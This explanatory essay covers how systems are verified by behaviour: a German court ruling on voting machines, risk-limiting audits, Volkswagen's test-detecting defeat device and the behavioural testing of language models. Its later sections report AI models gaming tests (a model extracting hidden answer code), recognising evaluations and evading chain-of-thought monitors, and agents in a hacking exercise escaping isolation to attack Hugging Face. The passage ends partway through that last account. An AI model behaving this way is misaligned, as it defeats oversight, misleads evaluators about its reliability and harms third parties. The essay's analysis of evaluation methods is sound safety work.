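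In March 2009 the court ruled that using these machines had been unconstitutional. It held that elections must be public, a principle it derived from the constitution's commitments to democracy, a republic and the rule of law. Citizens must therefore be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting "reliably and without special expert knowledge". With the Nedap machines, neither voters nor polling officials could tell whether the software had recorded and added up the votes correctly. Officials could use the printed total only to check that the number of votes matched the number of voters.

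The court gave several reasons why expert certification could not make up for this. Experts examine a machine long before the election, and only other specialists can judge their work. Publishing the source code would not have helped much, since most citizens cannot read it. The court also held that the state's duty to run elections properly is not enough to make them legitimate, because voters are handing power to the state and must be able to see that the transfer is lawful. It added that one faulty or altered program can affect every machine that runs it, whereas changing many paper ballots takes a lot of effort and somebody is likely to notice.

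The court rejected one of the Bundestag's arguments for the machines, that secret elections and public elections conflict, because secrecy protects only the marking of the ballot and everything that follows can be public. It also rejected speed as a justification, since officials usually had provisional results within hours without machines.

The court let the election stand because nothing suggested an error or manipulation. It left open whether the machines met the government's technical standards. It allowed electronic machines in future elections if there was a separate record for checking them, such as a printout that the voter inspects or a paper ballot that a scanner reads.

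The court's standard is less demanding than it may sound, because it requires only that citizens be able to check the count. A citizen who watches the count in one polling station learns nothing about the others and still depends on other people for the national total. But those people can include his neighbours and members of the losing party, and he could have gone to another station himself. The protection is weak if hardly anyone turns up to watch. The court was probably too confident in saying that fraud with paper ballots is virtually impossible under the existing rules, though it conceded that someone might manage it with great effort and a high risk of discovery.

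The Dutch had already abandoned the machines. *No e-voting in Germany*, from the European digital-rights association EDRi, reports that the Dutch government imposed a moratorium after hackers tampered with similar machines in 2006, and that Ireland banned electronic voting. According to the Brad Blog's *German High Court* (2009), the Dutch government decided in 2008 to withdraw approval from paperless machines and rejected a proposal for a new generation of machines. German towns could last use voting machines in a Bundestag election in 2005, according to the Federal Returning Officer's *Voting machines*.

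### Software independence

American officials were meanwhile revising the standards for certifying voting equipment. *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) proposed a property that the standards could require. A voting system is software-independent if an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the result. The software may contain a fault that nobody knows about, but if the fault changes the winner, it must leave evidence that somebody could find.

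Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, suggests imagining an adversary who can secretly replace all of a system's software. With a Nedap machine, she could change the winner without leaving any evidence outside the machine, because the only record of the votes is the one her program writes. With a scanner that reads hand-marked ballots, her program can report a false total, but it cannot change the marks on the paper, so anyone who counts the ballots will get a different total.

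Rivest sums up the approach as "Verify the election results, not the voting system". He thought it was effectively impossible to show that complex voting software was free of serious errors on an election budget, and an expert inspection like Darlington's would have cost far too much. He also considered cheaper checks. Officials can cast known votes on a few machines during the election, but a dishonest program might get a signal that it is being tested. They can also confirm that a machine is running the certified program, but that program may have errors.

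With a paper record, officials can also correct a wrong result by counting the ballots. Rivest calls a system strongly software-independent if officials can both detect a wrong result and correct it without holding another election.

Some cryptographic voting systems are software-independent too. The voter takes home a coded receipt that lets her check that the system recorded her vote correctly, without showing anyone how she voted. But few people can follow the mathematics, so such a system might meet Rivest's definition and still fail the German court's test. Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues (2023) write in *A Declaration of Software Independence* that a voting system should produce enough evidence to convince "reasonable observers" that the result is correct. The German court would presumably count a person with no technical training as a reasonable observer.

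Software independence is a property of the equipment and does not guarantee that anyone will check the result. Rivest says that a scanner system has the property even if officials never audit it. In *Software Independence*, the manufacturer VotingWorks responds to a certification requirement by explaining that voters mark paper by hand and that its scanners produce records suitable for an audit, which election officials still have to carry out.

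### Auditing an election with a sample

Officials can usually check an election result by reading a random sample of ballots by hand, which is faster than counting them all. A risk-limiting audit has a known maximum chance, called the risk limit, of letting a wrong result stand. A result counts as wrong only if it names the wrong winner, since small errors in the totals are almost unavoidable. *BRAVO* (Lindeman, Stark and Yates, 2012) describes a simple version called a ballot-polling audit, in which people draw ballots at random and read them. It needs nothing from the machines except the result they reported.

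Suppose the machines report that Adams beat Baker by 55 per cent to 45, and the risk limit is 5 per cent. The auditors proceed as follows:

1. They write down the number 1.
2. They draw a ballot at random. If it is for Adams, they multiply the number by 1.1. If it is for Baker, they multiply it by 0.9. They then return the ballot and draw again.
3. If the number reaches 20, they stop and confirm that Adams won.
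4. If it does not get there, they eventually count all the ballots by hand, and that count decides the election.

Each multiplier is the probability of drawing a ballot for that candidate if the reported result is right, divided by the probability if the candidates tied. For Adams this is 0.55 ÷ 0.5, or 1.1, and for Baker it is 0.45 ÷ 0.5, or 0.9. The running number is therefore how many times more likely the sample is under the reported result than under a tie. The target of 20 is 1 divided by the risk limit of 0.05.

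To see why this works, suppose the candidates really tied. Each ballot is then equally likely to multiply the number by 1.1 or by 0.9, which average exactly 1. This is like a gambler staking a tenth of his money on each toss of a fair coin. If a thousand such gamblers start with £1 each and go home if they reach £20, together they should still have about £1,000, because fair bets don't change the total on average. If more than 50 of them typically went home with £20, the total would be more than £1,000. So on average at most 5 per cent of them can reach £20, however long they play. If Baker really won, the bets are worse than fair and the number is even less likely to reach 20.

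*ALPHA* (Stark 2022) gives the formal version of this proof. It lets auditors check the number after every ballot and stop as soon as it reaches 20. The proof holds whether the wrong result came from a bug, a hacker or a clerk's mistake. The 5 per cent is the chance of confirming a result if that result is wrong. The share of confirmed results that are wrong is a different figure, which also depends on how often machines name the wrong winner.

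The size of the sample depends on luck. Thirty-two votes for Adams in a row would end the audit, but this is very unlikely. Here is where the number stands after 600 ballots with different splits:

| Votes for Adams | Votes for Baker | Running number |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 0.05 |
| 315 | 285 | 1.0 |
| 325 | 275 | 7.4 |
| 330 | 270 | 20.2 |

A sample of 600 ballots that exactly matches the reported result, 330 to 270, just reaches the target. The general calculation gives the same sample size. If the report is right, the logarithm of the number grows on average by 0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9, or about 0.0050, with each ballot. It has to reach ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 3.0 ÷ 0.0050 = 600 ballots. *RAIRE* (Blom, Stuckey and Teague, 2019) has a slightly fuller formula that gives 608.

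Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues (2018), in *Bernoulli Ballot Polling*, give a rule of thumb for the average sample size as 2 × ln(1 ÷ risk limit) ÷ margin². This also gives about 600 ballots for a ten-point margin. Halving the margin to five points quadruples the average to 2,400, and a one-point margin raises it to about 60,000. They warn that a sample of the average size is enough only a little more than half the time, and that auditors who want a 90 per cent chance of finishing in one round should draw two to four times as many ballots. The number of voters matters much less. In their simulations with a five-point margin, about 7,000 ballots gave a 90 per cent chance of finishing whether 100,000 people had voted or ten million.

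The table's second row shows the method's weakness. If Adams really got 52.5 per cent, he won comfortably, but the number tends to stay around 1, so the auditors may end up counting every ballot. This wastes work, though it does not make them more likely to confirm a wrong result. Stark's method reduces the waste by adjusting the multipliers to the ballots drawn so far. Auditors can also save work if the system keeps a record of each ballot that they can compare with the paper. Stark (2023) calculates that Georgia's 2022 audit tabulated more than 231,000 ballot cards, whereas a method that made better use of the machines' data would have needed about 1,300.

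Nobody should be able to predict which ballots the auditors will draw, so Colorado officials roll ten-sided dice twenty times in public and feed the digits into a published program that picks the ballots. Anyone can run the program with those digits and get the same list. But Ottoboni and colleagues point out that nobody can tell afterwards whether the staff pulled the right papers from the boxes, so observers have to be there to watch them do it.

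A layperson can watch the dice, read the ballots and do the multiplication, but to understand why the auditors stop at 20, she has to follow the argument about the gamblers or trust somebody who has. A risk-limiting audit is therefore harder for the public to follow than a full hand count, though much easier than the machine's code.

### What the audit assumes about the paper

Auditors can only find out how the ballots in the boxes are marked. If somebody has swapped a box, they may count correctly and still confirm a stolen election. Stark therefore requires officials to establish first that the record is trustworthy, by showing that they have kept the ballots secure. Comparing the number of ballots with the number of people who voted will reveal missing or extra ballots, but not a swap that leaves the total unchanged.

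The paper ballot must also show what the voter wanted. A hand-marked ballot normally does, because the voter made the marks. In some places, voters instead use a touch-screen computer called a ballot-marking device, which prints the completed ballot. If its software prints the wrong name, the error is already on the paper when the audit begins, and only the voter can catch it.

Voters can detect errors on their printed ballots well if they try. Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, secretly changed some votes on printed ballots and then required people to look for changes. The participants made only four mistakes in 1,440 contests. But polling staff do not normally require voters to check. *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (2020) concludes that voters mostly can verify their ballots but mostly don't.

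Suppose faulty devices switch 1,000 of 100,000 votes from one candidate to the other, which moves the margin by two points. If one in twenty of the affected voters notices, 50 people across all polling stations will ask for a new ballot. Staff will find it hard to tell them from people who touched the wrong name, and because the vote is secret, the voters cannot prove what they touched. Even if officials believe all 50, they cannot tell which other ballots are wrong.

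Experts disagree about whether machine-marked ballots can be trusted. Rivest counted ballot-marking devices as software-independent because he assumed that enough voters would be observant, and he suggested educating voters if they were not. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) treats a ballot as verified if the voter had the chance to examine it, even if the voter barely looked. Stark holds that machine-marked ballots cannot be considered a trustworthy record. His position is safer while most voters do not check their ballots. But hand-marked ballots can be ambiguous, because some voters circle names or only half fill in an oval, and somebody then has to decide what they meant.

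### Audits up to 2026

Colorado began routine statewide risk-limiting audits in 2017. By 2022, according to Stark, fifteen American states had authorised or required such audits by law, and Denmark had tried them. Texas began its first statewide audit of this kind in November 2026, under laws passed in 2021. Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026) reports that officials streamed the dice rolls live. The reported margin in the Senate race was nearly 1.2 million votes out of about 10 million, or roughly 12 points. With a 5 per cent risk limit, a ballot-polling audit of such a result would need about 400 ballots on average.

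In Kansas that month, the winning candidate for secretary of state led by 5,600 votes out of about 1.1 million, or half a percentage point. The rule of thumb gives an average sample of about 240,000 ballots, more than a fifth of the total. In races this close, ballot polling saves little work compared with a full count. KSAL's *November Election Certified Following Audits* reports that the state's own audit of close races shifted fewer than 100 votes across three statewide contests. The elections director attributed the discrepancies to ballots that voters had marked badly.

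Wyoming took a simpler approach in 2026 and required counties to hand-count 5 per cent of the ballots in certain races. Wyoming Public Radio's *23 counties confirm machine tabulator accuracy after hand count audit* (2026) reports that all 23 counties confirmed the machines' results, and that the counties that gave figures each spent about $500 or less. In Campbell County the auditors found ten discrepancies and attributed them all to mistakes in the hand count. A hand count is useful even if people make more mistakes than the machine, because a software fault cannot affect it. But the percentage is the same whatever the margin, so counties do unnecessary work after a landslide and may count too few ballots in a close race.

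After Georgia's June 2026 runoffs, people in all 159 counties hand-counted 401 batches of ballots, and their counts were in more than 99.99 per cent agreement with the machines'. The Citizen's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026) reports that the state published the machine tally for every batch. Before the audit, an official had posted a short code computed from the file of tallies. Anyone could recompute the code from the published file and check that nobody had changed the tallies to fit the hand count.

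After the November election, a company examined images of 4.2 million ballots and found discrepancies in 204, according to CBS News' *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit* (2026). This check covered far more ballots than the June audit, but unlike a hand count, it relied on the images matching the paper. Georgia's ballot-marking devices also print each vote as text for the voter and as a QR code for the scanner, so voters cannot read the part that the scanner counts. Legislators voted to ban QR codes from the official count starting in July 2026, but later postponed the ban to January 2027. The state plans to have a new system in place for 2028.

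Some elections are still hard to audit in this way. Blom, Stuckey and Teague showed that a small sample is usually enough when voters rank the candidates for a single seat. *3+ Seat Risk-Limiting Audits for Single Transferable Vote Elections* (Blom, Ek and colleagues, 2025) tested audits for three or more seats on data from Scottish council elections. The audits could often verify most of the winners, but the chance of verifying all of them fell sharply as the number of seats grew.

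An audit also cannot make anyone accept the result. In Boulder County, Colorado, three Republicans and three Democrats checked 289 ballots after the July 2026 primary count and found no discrepancies, according to the county's *Official Results for 2026 Statewide Primary Election Posted following successful Risk-Limiting Audit* (2026). The Republican on the board that certifies the result still refused to sign. He said his reasons had more to do with state election policy and the Secretary of State. The other members certified the election without him.

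## Volkswagen diesels and a machine that recognised its test

Rivest warned that a rigged voting machine might get a signal that officials were testing it. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars instead used the car's own sensors to check whether the car was being tested in a laboratory, and cleaned the exhaust fully only while a test seemed possible. Regulators approved these cars for years. Then researchers drove two of them around California with instruments on board and measured many times the legal amount of nitrogen oxides, a group of gases that damage the lungs and help form smog.

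### The test on rollers

A laboratory tests a car's emissions on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. A driver follows a pattern that sets the car's speed at every moment, and instruments analyse the exhaust. The main American pattern, the FTP-75, imitates a city trip with 23 stops. It lasts about 31 minutes and covers 17.8 km at an average of 34 km/h.

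In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues explain why the test's driving pattern is fixed and public. Any independent laboratory can repeat the test under the same conditions, so the results are comparable and manufacturers can see that the test is fair. But a manufacturer also knows exactly what the car will be doing throughout the test, and can program it to behave differently the rest of the time.

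General Motors had exploited a cruder difference between the test and ordinary driving in its Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Laboratories then ran the emissions test with the air conditioning off, and the car's software fed the engine more fuel when the air conditioning was on. The extra fuel cured a stalling problem but put carbon monoxide over the limit. The company paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

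### How the software inferred a test

Volkswagen had a motive to cheat because controlling nitrogen oxides makes a diesel worse in other ways. Sending some exhaust back through the engine reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out the soot filter. A nitrogen oxide trap stores the gases, but the engine has to burn extra fuel every few minutes to clear it. A third method injects urea into the exhaust from a tank that has to be kept filled. Contag and colleagues cite a New York State complaint alleging that Volkswagen's soot filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, when the law required 120,000.

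American law bans defeat devices, which it defines as devices that make emission controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect to meet. It allows exceptions, such as for devices that protect the engine from damage. Volkswagen's defeat device was software in the engine's control computer. If the temperatures and air pressure were within set limits when the engine started, the software treated the drive as a possible test and checked for signs that it wasn't one.

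The software's best evidence of a test came from comparing time with distance. For each test pattern, it stored the minimum and maximum distance the car should have covered at each moment. At the FTP-75's average speed, a car covers about 3.4 km in six minutes, while a car on a motorway at 100 km/h covers 10 km. Once the car had gone outside the limits for every stored pattern, the software switched to its normal driving settings. Later versions also checked the steering wheel for some patterns, since a car on rollers doesn't need to be steered.

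The software could safely mistake a slow drive through town for a test, because the car would then only run clean for longer than Volkswagen wanted. The opposite mistake would have made the car fail a regulator's test, so the software treated every drive as a test until there was evidence that it wasn't.

### Three cars in California

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation, started the road study. European researchers had found that diesel cars on the road emitted four to seven times the European limits for nitrogen oxides, and the ICCT wanted similar measurements in the United States. It turned to West Virginia University, whose researchers proposed a budget of about $194,000 with several options and received $69,387, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

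*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of three cars, called A, B and C. A and B had the same 2.0-litre engine, but A had a nitrogen oxide trap and B used urea. C had a 3.0-litre engine and also used urea. The researchers rented two of the cars and got the third from a private owner. They fitted each car with portable instruments that measured the exhaust continuously, then drove it on set routes in and around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. They also had A and B tested at the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator.

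Dividing their averages by the US limit of 0.043 grams per kilometre gives these results for nitrogen oxides:

| Test | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, FTP-75 | 0.5 times the limit | 0.4 | Not tested |
| Los Angeles, highway | 14 | 8 | 1.1 |
| Los Angeles, city | 23 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Mountain road | 35 | 16 | 9.5 |
| San Diego, city | 34 | 16 | No data |
| San Francisco, city | No data | 19 | 1.2 |

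The city route in Los Angeles is the most revealing because it closely follows the streets engineers used to develop the original American test pattern. On that route, A emitted about 45 times as much per kilometre as in the laboratory, and B about 50 times as much.

The researchers could rule out several innocent explanations. They had compared the portable instruments with the laboratory's and found no fault codes in the cars' computers. Cold engines could not explain the difference, because the road tests began with warm engines and emissions are usually higher after a cold start. The equipment and passengers made cars A and B roughly 150 to 180 kg heavier than in the laboratory test, far too little to explain such a gap. Car C showed that a diesel could stay near the limit on ordinary roads, though not on a mountain.

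Car B's emission controls could also work outside the laboratory. On a trip of about 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle, its emissions averaged six times the limit but stayed below it on some flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h.

Thompson and colleagues suggested that B's catalyst might be too small, or that the car might be saving urea so that owners would not have to refill the tank as often. They did not accuse anyone of cheating. They took the good laboratory results as further confirmation that A and B were "operating as intended", by which they meant that nothing was broken. They also warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars. The report did not name the makers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified A and B as Volkswagens.

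### The admission

A car can emit more on the road than in the test without having a defeat device, because its emission controls may be too weak for anything harder than a gentle test. The California regulator and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore asked Volkswagen to explain the results. The company blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it recalled cars to update their software. California tested the updated cars and found little improvement, and none of Volkswagen's explanations fitted the results. The regulators made clear that they would not approve the company's 2016 diesels without a better explanation. Volkswagen then admitted that it had installed a defeat device.

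The EPA announced the violation on 18 September 2015. The first notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, according to Automotive Fleet's *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs* (2015), and the EPA said they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A few days later Volkswagen admitted that 11 million diesels worldwide used the software, as Scientific American reported. In November the company told the EPA that the problem affected all its 3.0-litre diesels from model years 2009 to 2016 as well, according to the EPA's *All 3.0-Liter Diesel Engine Vehicles Affected* (2015).

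ICCT (2015) reports that American regulators checked manufacturers' results by running confirmatory tests on about 15 per cent of vehicles, while the European Union had no equivalent. But repeating the laboratory test could not expose software that recognised it. A car with a good defeat device passes just as a car without one does, so a pass does not help anyone tell them apart. In the election audit for Adams and Baker, each ballot multiplied the running number by 1.1 or 0.9. Here each pass multiplies the odds that the car has no defeat device by about 1, so even a thousand passes leave those odds roughly unchanged.

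A machine's track record therefore supports trust only if the machine behaves the same way in tests as in use. Engineers at Darlington could try to meet this condition by simulating realistic emergencies. Volkswagen's software made the condition much harder to meet, because testers had to keep the car from detecting the test. Language models raise a similar problem, called evaluation awareness, even if nobody programmed them to recognise a test.

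### Tracing the mechanism in the code

The investigators found the cheating by comparing how the cars behaved under test with how they behaved in use. This was black-box testing, which judges a system only by its inputs and outputs. Starting with the code would have been much harder. The diagram of Volkswagen's detection logic that Contag and colleagues reproduce is on page 3,102 of the engine computer's 8,771-page documentation. The documentation calls the function an "acoustic condition", so an inspector who reached that page might have thought it concerned engine noise.

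Contag and colleagues knew what they were looking for, and they used manuals and software that car enthusiasts trade online, as well as official updates from Volkswagen's website for repair shops. They could not be certain that every manual was genuine, but they checked the important parts against the code. They then wrote a program to search other versions of the software for the same trick. It looked for code that used the elapsed time to look up two limits and checked whether the distance lay between them. If the limits matched a known test pattern, the program reported a potential defeat device. It found 406 in 926 software files.

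A search like this can miss a defeat device that works differently. Contag and colleagues found no distance check in the software of a Fiat 500X, but they found a timer by reading its documentation and code. After the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, the software cleared the nitrogen oxide trap less often. The standard European test lasted less than 20 minutes. The documentation labelled one set of rules "real driving" and the other "homologation", meaning official approval. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a laboratory test. A timer works without detecting one, but Contag and colleagues still considered it a defeat device.

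The code showed how the cheating worked and which software versions contained it, information that road measurements could not provide. Contag and colleagues also found strong evidence that Bosch, which supplied the computers, had written the code for both devices and that the carmakers had switched them on. But someone had to notice the high emissions first to know which code to search.

### Testing on European roads

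European officials were already preparing road tests before the scandal. ICCT (2014) combined the West Virginia measurements with European data, covering 15 diesel cars, 97 trips and more than 140 hours of driving. Almost all the organisations that supplied the European data belonged to the European Commission's working group on road tests. According to Thompson and colleagues, the Commission had considered two promising methods: portable instruments on the road and a randomly generated speed pattern in the laboratory. Either would stop software from recognising a test by its fixed speed pattern.

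After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. An article from the University of Michigan reports that about 90 per cent exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit they had met in the laboratory, and that average emissions were more than six times the limit. Many manufacturers said their software reduced emissions controls only where the law allowed it, such as to protect the engine.

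From September 2017 the European Union required new car models to pass a road test as well as the laboratory test. The driver takes the car through town, along country roads and onto a motorway for 90 to 120 minutes, while portable instruments measure the exhaust. Traffic and weather make every trip different, so a car can no longer identify a test just by matching a stored speed pattern. Even manufacturers that don't cheat now have to build emission controls that work in ordinary driving. However, results from different trips are harder to compare, and at first the rules allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides.

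The road test still does not cover all driving. It limits temperature, altitude and climbing, and a manufacturer can design a car to run clean only within those limits. The rules allow at most 1,200 metres of climbing per 100 km. The mountain route in California climbed about 1,000 metres over 59 km, or more than 1,700 metres per 100 km, so it would not qualify. Car C was far over the emissions limit only on that route. Software could also, in principle, detect the portable instruments, because they add weight and change what is attached to the exhaust.

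Investigators can look for such tricks by repeating the laboratory test with one condition changed, such as starting with a warm engine or letting the car run for longer before the test starts. A sudden jump in emissions after a small change is suspicious, because physical causes usually act more gradually. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* describes a seven-step method for finding suspicious emission controls by testing vehicles, because the code is so hard for outsiders to assess.

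### In court

Volkswagen paid more than $20 billion in fines and compensation in the United States. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud, and they have appealed. According to the dpa-AFX news agency's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess*, the last of the large trials there began more than eleven years after the scandal broke and has six defendants, with dates scheduled until December 2028. The court has provisionally halted the case against Martin Winterkorn, the former chief executive, because of his health. He denies any criminal responsibility.

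In London, 1.6 million claimants sued other carmakers. In July 2026 the High Court rejected most of the claims it had examined, which concerned 20 sample vehicles from five manufacturers. Fountain Court's *Judgment handed down in the Pan-NOx Emissions litigation* (2026) explains that the judge counted something as a defeat device only if it detected the official test and was meant to make the emission controls work better during it. She found unlawful devices in one Mercedes and two Peugeot-Citroën models. Mercedes disputes the finding against it, and Peugeot-Citroën's owner, Stellantis, says all its vehicles comply with the rules.

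The judge departed from rulings by the European Union's highest court, which has taken a wider view of what counts as a defeat device. According to Solicitors Journal's *High Court ruling leaves car owners uncertain*, she accepted that most of the sample cars would contain unlawful devices if her interpretation was wrong. Under her definition, a car that weakens its emission controls in cold weather but does not detect tests can be legal, even if it pollutes far more on a winter road than in a warm laboratory.

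## Testing language models by their behaviour

Researchers could search Volkswagen's software for a timer or a distance check because programmers had put one there. A language model, by contrast, is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that training sets automatically as the network learns to predict text. Engineers write the training program, but nobody writes a rule for how the finished model will answer a medical question or whether it will delete a file when it has tools. Most of what people know about a model therefore comes from giving it work and looking at the results.

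### Tasks, scorers and repeated runs

A behavioural test needs tasks, a scorer that marks each attempt, and enough runs to show how often the model succeeds. If the task is to repair a faulty program, the scorer is usually another program that checks whether the repair works, since people can't mark thousands of attempts by hand. Testers repeat each task because a model chooses its words partly at random, so it may fail a task it completed earlier. Anyone who uses the result then has to judge whether the model will do as well on work outside the test.

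METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, runs the best-known test of this kind. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR works it out:

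1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has only an estimate.
2. It connects the model to a program that gives it tools, and runs it six times on each of more than a hundred tasks. A model working in this way, over many steps, is called an agent.
3. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated and correct the scores.
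4. METR fits a curve that shows success becoming less likely as the human time increases, and reads off where the curve crosses 50 per cent.

The curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of the human time, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. It can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and b is 1. It should then succeed at 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour ones. To reach 99 per cent, the tasks would have to be so short that an expert finished them in about 73 seconds.

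A time horizon is therefore a poor measure of reliability, which matters most to someone who wants to leave a job to the machine. METR also publishes an 80 per cent horizon, but not a 99 per cent one. Measuring that would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

A model usually finishes a task several times faster than a person, so a two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that it can work unattended for two hours. Its chance of success differs from one two-hour task to another, rather than always being 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time at a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so an employer would need to know which group a job belonged to.

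METR's tasks come with little background, so it compares the model with someone new to the work, such as a freelancer. Real jobs are messier than these tasks, and METR has found that models do worse on messy tasks. They also do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically, because a program can pass every automatic check and still be one that no colleague would accept.

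### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could not settle on a score because the model cheated so much. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. The estimate depends almost entirely on what METR does with those runs:

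| How a cheating run counts | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

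METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure is sensible if the user wants honest work, but it treats a model that took a shortcut as if it could not have done the task properly, which may be wrong. Counting cheating as success would make more sense for someone worried about hackers, who don't care whether a method is allowed. Excluding the runs with cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks, where it needed data most. Even the lowest estimate could be too high, because any cheating the reviewers missed counts as success.

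METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research, but it had to rely on the long-term trend and on other test results that OpenAI supplied. This evidence is reasonable grounds for a rough judgment, but it is weaker than an independent measurement because OpenAI supplied some of it about its own model.

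### Running out of difficult tasks

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail at many of them. By May 2026 it was running short of such tasks. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

Longer tasks are expensive to make. If METR asks three professionals to spend a 40-hour week on the same task, it pays for 120 hours of work to find out how long one task takes, and some of the professionals may fail. Tasks that can be scored automatically are also the easiest to train a model on, so they may not stay difficult for long.

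Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's replacement task set in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the new set includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites another outlet's report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

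The models did much worse at tasks that required judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A buyer who saw only the time horizon would probably overestimate their ability at such tasks, because it is based mostly on work that a program can grade.

The technology writer Naam makes a similar complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google. He argues that models can handle much shorter tasks in real research than the charts imply, and that the gap is growing. This is a strong argument against treating METR's horizon as a forecast of what a model will do in an office, but METR itself warns against doing so.

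The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had the same trouble with a hacking test. It spent five months building a simulated company network and expected no model released in 2026 to break in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, tested without the public version's safeguards, broke in on all twelve attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

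The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, which shows with 95 per cent confidence that its success rate on that network is at least 78 per cent. The result does not show how much harder a network the model could have broken into, and AISI itself described the results as a minimum. A perfect score is useful evidence that a model can do something dangerous, but finding the model's limits requires tests that it fails.

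### Models that recognise a test

A model's failure at a task is good evidence of a limit only if the model was trying to succeed. Good behaviour can also mislead if the model recognises the test, as Volkswagen's cars did. A language model may recognise tests without anybody intending it to, because it has learned from a great deal of text, including text about testing AI. For example, a scenario in which an invented company has left its safe unlocked looks like a test. A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises, or says, that it is being tested.

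Testers usually detect a model's awareness that it is being tested by reading its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text it writes before its answer. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that models often mentioned being evaluated in this text. They also found evidence that this awareness made models less likely to withhold or distort information.

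Test results can mislead when a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half the tests, the testers will measure a rate of 5 per cent. If the next version recognises 95 per cent of them, the testers will measure 0.5 per cent and may report a tenfold improvement, even though the new version still misbehaves in 10 per cent of real tasks.

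Newer models have not become easier to test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason substantially about its test environment. In a safety report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Mowshowitz concludes that, unless OpenAI changes course, later versions will always recognise when they are being tested. One comparison can't support that conclusion, but his worry that a model can recognise a test without writing so is well founded. Counting written mentions of being tested therefore gives only a lower limit on how often a model recognises a test.

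Sol's obvious cheating somewhat reassured METR, because OpenAI had noticed the bad behaviour and reported it. METR might worry more if a future model showed much less bad behaviour, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR could not tell such a model from an honest one from outside the company, and says that checking would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

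### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, an OpenAI test harmed Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data and had no part in the test. OpenAI was running a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents, some using GPT-5.6 Sol and others an unreleased model. It intended to keep every agent isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

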